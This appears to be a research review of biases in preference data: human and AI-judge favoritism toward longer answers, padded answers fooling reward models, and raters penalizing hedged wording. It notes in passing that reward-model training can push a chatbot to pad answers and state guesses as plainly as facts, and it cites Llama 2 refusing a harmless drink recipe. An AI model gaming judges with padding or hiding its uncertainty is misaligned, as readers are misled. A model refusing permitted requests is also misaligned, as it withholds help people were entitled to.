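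On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. This figure isn't comparable to the 28% from Chatbot Arena, because they measured length by the absolute difference in tokens rather than the relative difference, and some of the vocabulary measures they adjusted for overlap with length.

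### Human labels in training datasets

Votes on public sites mostly serve to rank models. For training data, the simplest measure is how often the rule "choose the longer answer" matches the label. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied the rule to three datasets, only one of which has labels from human raters:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer matches the label |
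|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters compared long answers to general questions | 55.7% |
| Stack | The answer with more upvotes on the Stack Exchange sites counts as preferred | 59.6% |
| RLCD | No rater: a model wrote one answer under a prompt for a good response and the other under a prompt for a bad one | 63.1% |

Raters in WebGPT preferred the longer answer in about 56% of comparisons, modestly more than the 50% expected if length had no effect. The dataset has about 19,600 comparisons, so sampling error is less than one percentage point, too small to explain the preference. The upvotes in Stack also come from people, but those people did not necessarily compare the two answers, and answers posted earlier have more time to collect votes.

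The human labels have the weakest link with length, but that doesn't show that people favor longer answers less than automatic labelers do, because the datasets also differ in subject and average answer length (45 tokens in RLCD and 236 in Stack). A fair comparison needs human and automatic labels for the same pairs.

### Do longer answers simply contain more?

The most charitable explanation is that people choose longer answers because they are more informative. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that writes out its steps produces a longer answer that is also more likely to be right. Many questions also need detailed answers. A third of the RSI Arena questions that Huang and colleagues could classify were requests for an analysis or an explanation, and only 13% were requests for facts.

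If people want information, extra length should matter most when an answer is too short to be complete. The Compar:IA votes fit that prediction. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The typical answer on the site had 691 tokens, so many voters were probably choosing between two answers that both had enough information. But voters who used length as a sign of effort might produce the same pattern, if they marked down answers that looked skimpy and ignored length once both answers looked substantial.

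If voters' liking for length and formatting were pure error, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. After they adjusted for formatting, length and language together, agreement fell on six of the seven. The rank correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, and most of these benchmarks test mathematics, science or code, not the completeness of an explanation. Still, the results don't support the idea that the adjustment removes only bias.

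The second round of RSI Arena shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. One chatbot, whose median answer was 61 tokens long, came last in the first round. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent training it, saw the votes and trained it further, and the chatbot's median answer grew to 508 tokens. Its gap behind a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 386 rating points to 81 without adjustment for style, and from 207 to 35 with it. Either the longer answers were also better, or a single coefficient for length can't capture how much people dislike one-sentence answers.

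### Do people use length as a sign of quality?

A less charitable explanation is that people use length as a shortcut because correctness is slow to check. The crowdworkers recruited by Hosking and colleagues agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Longer answers are harder to check because they contain more claims.

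Raters can overlook errors when answers are hard to check, as programming answers often are. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose. In a smaller study, 12 programmers compared some of these answers with ones written by people. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, citing comprehensiveness and a polished style, and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. (An early draft gave the preference rate as 39%, a figure that still circulates.) The study didn't vary length separately, so polish may have influenced the programmers as much as thoroughness did.

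*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This is good evidence that people treat length as a sign of correctness. But participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who trusts a long explanation may still choose a shorter one when shown both.

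Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, gave evaluators deliberately flawed answers and found that the evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. The evaluators included crowdworkers, experts and language models, so the result doesn't reflect human raters alone. Marking down a short answer also isn't always a mistake, since the answer may leave out something the reader needs.

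Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may read the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they may also read length as a sign of effort. However, longer answers and answers from models that reason before replying usually take longer to load, so the wait itself may not explain the preference.

The Compar:IA votes offer mild evidence that length is not only a shortcut. Voters who have exchanged several messages with both models have more information than those who have seen a single answer, so they should need shortcuts less. The odds advantage from bold text shrank from 15.8% to 3.1% in longer conversations, but the advantage from length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change that could be chance. However, voters decide whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

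### Do the instructions ask for detail?

Raters may also favor long answers because their guidelines ask for thorough or detailed ones. A developer who measures length bias in their ratings is then partly measuring the effect of the guidelines.

Instructions to raters can't explain much of the preference for longer answers on voting sites, because visitors write most of the questions themselves and decide what makes one answer better. Instructions could matter more in paid labeling, so a dataset's guidelines are worth reading before comparing its length preference with another dataset's.

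### What would separate the explanations

More votes on natural answers won't settle the question, however many there are. The explanations make different predictions about three experiments:

- **Padding an answer without adding facts.** If people want information, the padded version should win no more than half of the comparisons. If they use length as a sign of quality, it should win more.
- **Making the answers easier to check.** Giving raters a reliable reference answer should weaken a preference that comes from the cost of checking. It should not weaken a preference for useful detail.
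- **Changing the instructions.** If the guidelines cause the preference, it should shrink when they drop the request for detail, with the answers themselves unchanged.

The explanations can all be partly true, so each experiment should measure how much the preference changes. The padded pairs also need questions that raters can't answer from their own knowledge. Otherwise raters can check the answers easily, and the experiment leaves out the cases where a shortcut is most tempting.

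LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on artificially lengthened answers, but they used only 100 pairs and did not vary how easily raters could check the answers.

### When people prefer the shorter answer

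Shorter answers win often enough that length alone is a poor guide to the result of any single comparison. In the first round of RSI Arena, they won 28% of the decisive votes, and 43% when the two answers were close in length. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers preferred human-written answers to ChatGPT's most of the time, although ChatGPT's were comprehensive. The programmers had enough experience to judge the content, and people who need working code have a practical reason to dislike reading extra text around it.

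A good model can lose votes when its answers become more concise. The median answer from the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra trained fell from 519 tokens to 305 between the two rounds of RSI Arena. Huang and colleagues note that the chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA's reference model, but this was in the ratings adjusted for style. In the unadjusted ratings, it fell from 21 points behind the reference model to 93 points behind. The questions and the chatbot's training had also changed, so brevity may not account for the whole loss. A developer who looked only at the unadjusted ratings would still have had a reason to make the answers longer again.

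## Whether AI judges favor length more than humans do

AI judges often favor length more than people do on the same answers, in several cases by a clear margin. The gap is clearest for padded answers, which people chose in about a third of pairs and reward models chose in about 60%. However, at least one judge shows no preference for length, and in two datasets people favored longer answers more than the judges did.

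Comparing human raters and AI judges on the same pairs of natural answers partly accounts for the fact that longer answers may also be better. Better quality gives both a reason to choose the longer answer, so a difference in how often they do so needs another explanation. One possible explanation is noise in the human labels, which can shrink a preference but not reverse it. For example, suppose careful raters would choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, but they guess at random in a fifth of them. They would then choose the longer answer 58% of the time, and a judge with the same preference that never guesses would seem to favor length by 2 percentage points more.

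### The first tests, in 2023

Zheng and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, tested AI judges for length bias with repetitive lists. According to Saito and colleagues, Zheng's team lengthened list answers to questions such as "What are examples of fruits that are round?" by repeating items, then asked judges to compare them with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Repetition is easy to spot, so GPT-4's result may not mean that it had mostly overcome the length bias of older models. The test also did not compare the judges with people.

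Saito and colleagues made that comparison with ordinary answers. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared pairs of conversations with AI assistants and labeled the more helpful assistant, and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose between the same conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Its error rates in the two cases differed by 0.328, compared with 0.428 for GPT-3.5. By this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 far less than it did in the list test.

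The researchers concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do. That is probably right, but the size of the excess also depends on how often people chose the longer answer:

Excess = (1 − h) × e_short − h × e_long

Here h is the share of pairs in which people chose the longer answer, e_short is the judge's error rate where people chose the shorter one, and e_long is its error rate where they chose the longer one. Ignoring draws, a gap of 0.328 could mean several things:

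- If people chose the longer answer in half of the pairs, GPT-4 chose it about 16 points more often than they did.
- If people chose it in 60% of pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed in 20% of those, the excess is about 9 points.
- If people chose it in about 66% of pairs, and GPT-4 chose it equally often but independently of them, there is no excess.

### Comparisons on ordinary answers

A much larger study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), found that people and an AI judge both leaned slightly toward longer answers, and that people did so slightly more. It collected verdicts on 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each pair on a smartphone, and GPT-4-32K judged it with similar instructions. GPT-4-32K chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words. Both preferences weakened when the difference exceeded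 100 words, which the researchers suggest is because very long answers in these languages may contain gibberish.

People's slightly stronger preference for length may come from the method. The researchers compared a single verdict from the judge with the majority vote of three people, and a majority vote can exaggerate a preference. The judge also called fewer ties. When people had found made-up content in both answers, the judge picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4-32K did not favor length much more than people did on these answers, but weak evidence that people favored it more.

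For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation, then had three AI judges choose between the same answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

The judge's excess preference for length is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of test pairs, as in the earlier example with 100 pairs.

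The paper describes the size of the test set in two ways. In one place it is 15% of a sample of 5,074 pairs, or about 760, and in another it is 1,416. GPT-4o agreed with the labels about 69% of the time. Its 419 disagreements would mean 45% agreement on 760 pairs but 70% on 1,416, so the larger number fits. It gives these results:

| Judge | Judge chose longer, label shorter | Judge chose shorter, label longer | Excess preference for length | 95% interval |
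|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 | 5.4 points | 2.6 to 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 | 4.5 points | 1.7 to 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 | 2.3 points | −0.5 to 5.2 |

By McNemar's test, chance would produce a split as uneven as GPT-4o's about twice in 10,000 tries, Gemini's about twice in 1,000, and Llama 4's about once in eight. Llama 4 may therefore have no excess. The totals don't show whether Llama 4 really differs from GPT-4o; that would require comparing their verdicts pair by pair.

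An excess of 5.4 percentage points is small for any one verdict but can matter in a ranking. If people rated two models equally but one always wrote the longer answer, and the same excess applied, that model would win about 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. This is equivalent to a lead of about 38 points on the Arena's rating scale.

Llama 4's errors were divided almost evenly between long and short answers, more so than GPT-4o's, which Jahan and colleagues suggest reflects greater awareness of content. However, Llama 4 disagreed with the labels 431 times, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

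The human labels are also unusual. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer is a comment that was posted later than another but scored higher. This rule removes the advantage of posting early, but voters may not have compared the two answers. Such votes are noisy, which could account for part of the excess.

### When the human preference changes

The comparisons in *PARIKSHA* and *LFQA-HP-1M* consider only which answer is longer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of length after adjusting for other features, using two sets of answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, 102 researchers voted on 12,249 comparisons among 23 models. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators with PhD-level training voted on only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models.

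Four open-weight judges compared the same answers in both orders. The researchers then ran a separate regression for the people and for each judge, adjusting for the number and variety of sources an answer cites and for how much of its content is missing from the other answer. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

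| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | 21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 (7.6 to 12.6) | 9.1 (4.4 to 13.8) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.1 (8.4 to 13.8) | 11.2 (6.1 to 16.3) |
| Qwen3 30B | 9.4 (7.3 to 11.5) | 5.9 (0.2 to 11.5) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 (−1.5 to 1.4) | 2.0 (−2.0 to 5.9) |

On SciArena, people had no clear preference for length, while three of the four judges had a substantial one. On ResearchQA, people had a stronger preference for length than any of the judges. The judges' estimated preferences were fairly similar in the two datasets, so the comparison changed mostly because people's preferences did.

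The ResearchQA estimate of how much length affects human raters is probably too high. The SciArena regression includes a separate strength for each model that wrote answers, but the ResearchQA regression doesn't, because every pair compares GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of these models writes longer answers and people prefer it for another reason, the regression attributes that preference to length. The estimates for the AI judges have the same problem, but not necessarily to the same degree.

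The SciArena result is stronger because it is based on far more votes and more models. But its human raters could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the answers. Access to the sources may have left people with less need to judge answers by their length, so it's uncertain whether people without the sources would differ as much from the judges.

Skywork-Critic is the only one of the four judges trained specifically to compare answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that this training may explain its lack of length bias, but one model is little evidence for that. They also conclude that all the judges favor length on SciArena, which contradicts their own estimate for Skywork-Critic.

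### Padded answers

Natural answers can't show whether a judge that favors longer answers more than humans do is responding to length or to something that comes with it. The rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues come closer to isolating length. Each of their 100 length pairs contains a shorter and a longer version of the same response to a one-sentence question from Chatbot Arena. The researchers dropped pairs with ties or fully split votes, leaving 89. Human majorities chose the longer version in 30 of these pairs (33.7%). Four reward models chose it in 60.1% on average.

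The 95% interval for the human figure is about 24% to 44%, so people did prefer the shorter version. The reward models' preference for padding is less certain. A single model with a 60.1% skew on 89 pairs would have an interval of about 50% to 70%, and averaging four models trained on the same data narrows it only somewhat. But the 26-point gap between people and the reward models is too large to be chance.

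Majority voting may have widened the gap. If each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 34% of the time. The gap measured against individual votes would then be about 21 points. Noise in the human labels can't explain the gap, because noise would have moved the human rate toward 50%, not below it.

The reward models diverged from the raters on length, rather than amplifying a bias that the raters had. But both the raters and the reward models strongly preferred answers with list formatting to versions without it, so the gap on length is not just a general failure to match human choices.

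Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave the pairs to three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The prompt asked which response was better, allowed ties and didn't mention detail, so it can't explain the difference in the way that the MT-Bench prompt might.

Human raters rejected padded answers in most comparisons, which suggests that people on voting sites choose longer answers more for their content than because they see length as a sign of quality.

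The study's conditions may have encouraged careful reading, though. Each participant judged at most three pairs and had to justify every choice in writing, whereas a visitor to a voting site can skim two long answers and click. The longer versions may also have been worse to read. In the exercise example, people may have objected to the phrase "muscular fortification" rather than the length. Testing longer answers written in plain language would show whether people still prefer the concise version.

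### Judges that are neutral or prefer shorter answers

The average for a group of judges can hide large differences between them. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on its 50 expansion pairs. Three of the prompts it tried gave these scores, where a positive number means that the longer answer won more often and zero means no preference:

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis, scoring rubric and both answer orders |
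|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the minimal prompt, the longer answer won 22 more pairs than the shorter one when Llama judged and 20 more when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Claude judged, the shorter answer won six more pairs. Chance could easily produce that difference unless nearly all the other pairs were ties, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers concise answers.

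Llama 3.3 70B also favored longer answers in the SciArena and ResearchQA comparisons, so this preference appeared with different questions and prompts and under two methods of measurement.

All five judges could recognize missing content. With the minimal prompt, they chose the complete answer over the cut copy in 88% to 100% of the 25 truncation pairs. The GPT-4o and Claude results fit judges that value content and give little credit for padding. Llama and the Gemini models favored both the padded and the complete answers, and these two kinds of pair can't show why. The study describes those judges as favoring length regardless of content in one place and as partly recognizing quality in another.

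GPT-4o's neutrality and Claude's apparent preference for brevity both disappeared under other prompts. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06, and it did not reduce the preference for padding in any of the five judges. The rubric in the third prompt includes scores for completeness and reasoning depth, which might encourage a judge to reward longer answers, but the step-by-step prompt had a similar effect without a rubric. A claim that a judge "prefers concise answers" should therefore specify the prompt as well as the model.

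The prompts that increased Claude's score for padding also improved its agreement with human labels on MT-Bench. Agreement rose from 58% with the minimal prompt to 65% with step-by-step analysis and 70% with the combined prompt. So higher overall agreement with people is not evidence of a smaller length bias, and a developer who chooses a prompt by agreement alone could get a judge that favors padding more.

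People did not rate the expansion pairs, so the scores don't show which judges favor length more than humans do. A score of zero need not match human preferences. Human majorities chose the longer version in 34% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs and the shorter one in 66%, which would give a score of −0.33. If people reacted to the expansion pairs in the same way, even Claude, at −0.12, would be more favorable to padding than people are. This comparison is rough because the two sets of pairs differ.

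In *Judging the Judges*, two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content and preferred the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise human figure, but the gap is large for most of the judges. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so if a judge seems to favor length more than humans do on ordinary answers, part of the reason may be that it favors formatting more.

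Whether AI judges favor length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries better grades for faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong only when GPT-4 graded each summary separately, not when it compared two. Summaries are supposed to be short, so this finding may not apply to explanations or advice.

All the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and their results vary too much to predict how a newer one will behave. Anyone using a newer judge should test it on padded and shortened answers, with the prompt it will use in practice, and have people judge the same pairs.

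### Do judges reward information or length?

Hu, Song and colleagues defend AI judges by arguing that long answers win because they contain more information. GPT-4 tends to reject an answer pasted three times in a row, which supports their argument. If they are right, padding should not help an answer win.

Some of the other evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4 also rejected most of Zheng and colleagues' repetitive lists. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were close to neutral about padding but nearly always chose complete answers over cut ones. Hou and colleagues found that judges respond to content directly. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 to 18 points with the four judges and by 4 points with people.

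Other results do not fit the explanation that judges favor longer answers because they contain more information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 nearly always preferred the repetitive lists, although a repeated item adds no information. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored expanded answers with no new facts. On SciArena, three judges favored length by 9 to 11 points even after Hou and colleagues adjusted for unique content. The SciArena result is less decisive because the adjustment relied on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. If that measure missed some of the useful information in longer answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that information.

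Much of the conflict comes from differences in what counts as information. Hu and colleagues measured it with conditional entropy, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. An exact copy of an earlier paragraph therefore adds very little entropy, while a paraphrase adds more, even though the reader learns nothing new from it. By this measure, replacing "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training" adds information partly because the wording is unusual.

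A judge could therefore reward entropy and reject obvious repetition but still favor padding that a reader would rather skip. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people usually preferred the shorter version.

The human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M* provide similar evidence. Jahan and colleagues predicted them from nine measures of quality and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it scored higher on completeness or conciseness. They measured conciseness by the density of content words, which is only a rough guide to padding. Still, the result is consistent with people wanting an answer to cover the question without extra words.

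GPT-4 did well on the repetitive lists but still had a large gap in error rates on ordinary conversations. Tests of a judge should therefore include both repeated text and fluent elaboration that adds no new facts, since a chatbot is more likely to write the second kind of padding.

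## How assertive and hedged wording affects human raters

Human raters tend to score hedged answers lower than plain ones and rely on them less. They give little or no extra credit for confident phrases such as "I am certain" over plain statements, which already sound sure. Tone also affects how many mistakes raters notice. In one large experiment, raters marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones, although the assertive answers probably contained more.

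### Liking an answer, believing it and missing its errors

Suppose a chatbot writes, "I am confident that hard-boiled eggs keep for three weeks in the refrigerator," which is wrong. The confident opening could lead a reader to like the answer and give it a high score, to believe it and eat the eggs, or to miss the error when asked to look for one.

Believing an answer, liking it, and relying on it need not go together. Someone may believe a confident answer but find its tone irritating, or appreciate a hedge and then get the information elsewhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real chatbot conversations, makes a related distinction between trust, an attitude toward an agent, and reliance, a choice about how to behave. Preference labels mostly record liking, so an experiment on reliance can't show by itself which answers raters would choose.

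### Assertive and cautious versions of the same task

Hosking and colleagues measured both how much raters liked responses and how often they missed errors. They gave five models the same tasks (summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) under five conditions. In one condition, they added no extra instruction. In the other four, they told the model to be assertive, to be cautious, to use long words and technical terms, or to write as if for a child, and they hid this instruction from the raters.

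This produced 1,500 answers. As in their earlier experiment, separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality and marked errors, while a third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors the answers really contained. The results for factual errors, leaving out refusals, were:

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
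|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked too few errors in every condition, but the gap grew from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 points for assertive ones. They marked the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The pattern was similar for errors that misrepresented information in the request. Raters marked these in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

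Complex language did not have the same effect. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones. This difference was small, and the researchers also counted fewer errors in the complex answers.

Tone may affect how raters mark errors because it changes their overall impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. An irrelevant answer can still be factually correct, yet raters marked more factual errors in these answers. They probably decided the answer was bad and then marked it down on everything. Raters could treat a hesitant answer the same way.

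Raters also had little time. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven types of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair.

### What else the instructions changed

The cautious instruction changed what the answers contained as well as how they sounded. About a quarter of the answers it produced were refusals, and excluding them may skew the remaining cautious answers toward easier tasks. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

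Comparing raters with the researchers partly addresses this, since both groups judged answers from the same condition. But the cautious answers were shorter, and short answers are easier to check, so raters may have missed fewer errors in them regardless of tone.

Hosking and colleagues were themselves the "experts" in this comparison. They knew the hypothesis, and an assertive answer is easy to recognize even without seeing the instruction that produced it. They acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

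The sample was also small, with 300 examples across five conditions, or about 60 each. The percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 answers with no instruction and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance would seldom make the shortfall grow from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, but it could easily produce the rise from 16 with no instruction to 22. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that raters miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but weak evidence that they miss more in assertive answers than in those with no instruction.

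The results for liking were similar. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, and assertive answers scored only slightly higher than those written without an instruction.

Rated assertiveness correlated strongly with quality across the answers (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the direction of the relationship is unclear. An assertive tone may raise the quality score, or a good answer may sound more assured. The wording of the question may also have raised the correlation. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was under the label "Persuasiveness", and people are likely to call an answer persuasive when they think it is good.

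### Llama 2 and Command

If raters score assertive answers higher, training on their scores could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Llama 2 13B with Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning. At any given quality score, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

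The comparison can't establish that, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. Llama 2 also changed its style more when instructed to, so part of its assertiveness may come from following the assertive instruction more closely. With no instruction about tone, Llama 2 answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making the drink might be illegal or unsafe, and gave no recipe. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend repeating the test with equivalent base models.

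Command 52B had a higher average quality score than Llama 2 (3.72 compared with 3.52), and its answers were less assertive relative to their quality. This comparison is better evidence that an answer can be good without being assertive.

### A trivia game with the answers removed

To separate the effect of tone from that of content, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, hid the answers from participants. They asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later. Since they couldn't judge the answer itself, their choices depended almost entirely on the wording.

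Participants relied on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 10% of weakeners. Individual phrases show how quickly reliance fell as doubt increased:

| Opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
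| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

One person's choice moves each of these figures by 4 points, so small differences between phrases mean little. But "I think it's", a mild, everyday hedge, drew about half as much reliance as a plain statement.

The game probably exaggerates the effect of wording in ordinary use. Players could look up the answer without penalty, and people who see a whole answer can judge it by more than its wording. Relying on 10% of hedged answers may also be sensible, since people have good reason to check an answer they have been told is a guess.

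In another version of the game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. When Marvin used strengtheners only for correct answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, after 20 rounds participants were relying on 99% of answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with weakeners.

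Participants recovered less well from misplaced confidence than from misplaced hedging. When five early wrong answers came with strengtheners, participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. They averaged 86% in rounds where the wording matched the accuracy, compared with 98% for people who had instead seen five correct answers with weakeners. Each version had only 25 participants. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers, so the learning may look faster than it would among people in general. Raters who never find out which answers were right can't learn this way.

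In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the game without feedback, with 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages. Participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, well below the 89% in the original game, and 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The rate therefore depends on the phrases and the participants. The similarity between plain and confident wording was more consistent, and people tended to rely on plain statements even more than on strengtheners.

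Bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more routinely. A hedging penalty measured in English may therefore not apply to raters working in another language.

### What raters choose in preference datasets

The trivia game measured reliance, so Zhou and colleagues turned to preference datasets to see what raters like. They counted strengtheners and weakeners in four datasets behind a public reward model. (That model scored plain statements highest and weakeners lowest.)

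Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The researchers then compared the types of text directly:

- Raters chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.
- They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts.
- They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners.

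If these percentages are differences in win rate, plain text beat hedged text in about 54% or 55% of comparisons. That is a much smaller effect than in the trivia game, where a hedge reduced reliance from 86% to 10%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of certainty. Their counts are good evidence that raters don't favor certainty, since strengtheners had no advantage over plain text and even seem to have done worse. The evidence that raters particularly dislike uncertainty is weaker. Plain text beat text with strengtheners and text with weakeners by the same margin, so this claim rests mainly on the 8% difference between strengtheners and weakeners.

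That difference might reflect accuracy rather than wording. When Zhou and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and those with strengtheners 53% of the time. If hedged texts in the preference datasets were less accurate too, raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong. Also, one of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels don't show what people prefer.

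### Rewarding certainty or penalizing doubt

Hosking and colleagues found that quality rose with assertiveness, while Zhou and colleagues found no advantage for strengtheners. The two results are compatible if we split the preference for confident wording over hedged wording into two parts:

(strengthener − weakener) = (strengthener − plain) + (plain − weakener)

The reward for certainty is the difference between a strengthener and a plain statement, and the penalty for doubt is the difference between a plain statement and a weakener. A study that compares only confident and hedged answers measures the sum of the two and can't separate them. In the trivia game, the sum was 80 points, with 3 from the reward and 77 from the penalty.

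The same calculation for the other results gives:

| What the researchers measured | Reward for certainty | Penalty for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Believing: reliance in the trivia game | 3 points | 77 points |
| Liking: choices in the preference datasets | −9% | 9% |
| Missing errors: growth in the raters' shortfall in Hosking and colleagues' experiment | 6 points | 11 points |

The rows use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a row. Much of the raters' apparent preference for assertive wording looks like a penalty for expressed doubt, most clearly for reliance. The two effects are closer in size for missed errors, but those figures are less certain because the sample was small and the content differed.

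Whether raters reward certainty or penalize doubt affects what a chatbot learns from their labels. If they rewarded certainty, the chatbot would fill its answers with phrases like "I am certain", and its developers would soon notice. If they penalize doubt, it learns to drop its hedges and state guesses as plainly as facts. The wording then doesn't look overconfident, but readers will take the guesses as confident statements.

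One experiment supports the view that people don't reward confident wording. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee gave 156 people advice from a language model in the word-guessing game Codenames. Some received plain advice, others advice with expressions of certainty, and others advice with expressions of doubt. Plain advice led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not it was accurate. Expressions of certainty did worse than plain wording even though participants were judging the assistant they were using, and such judgments are closer to liking than the choice to look something up is.

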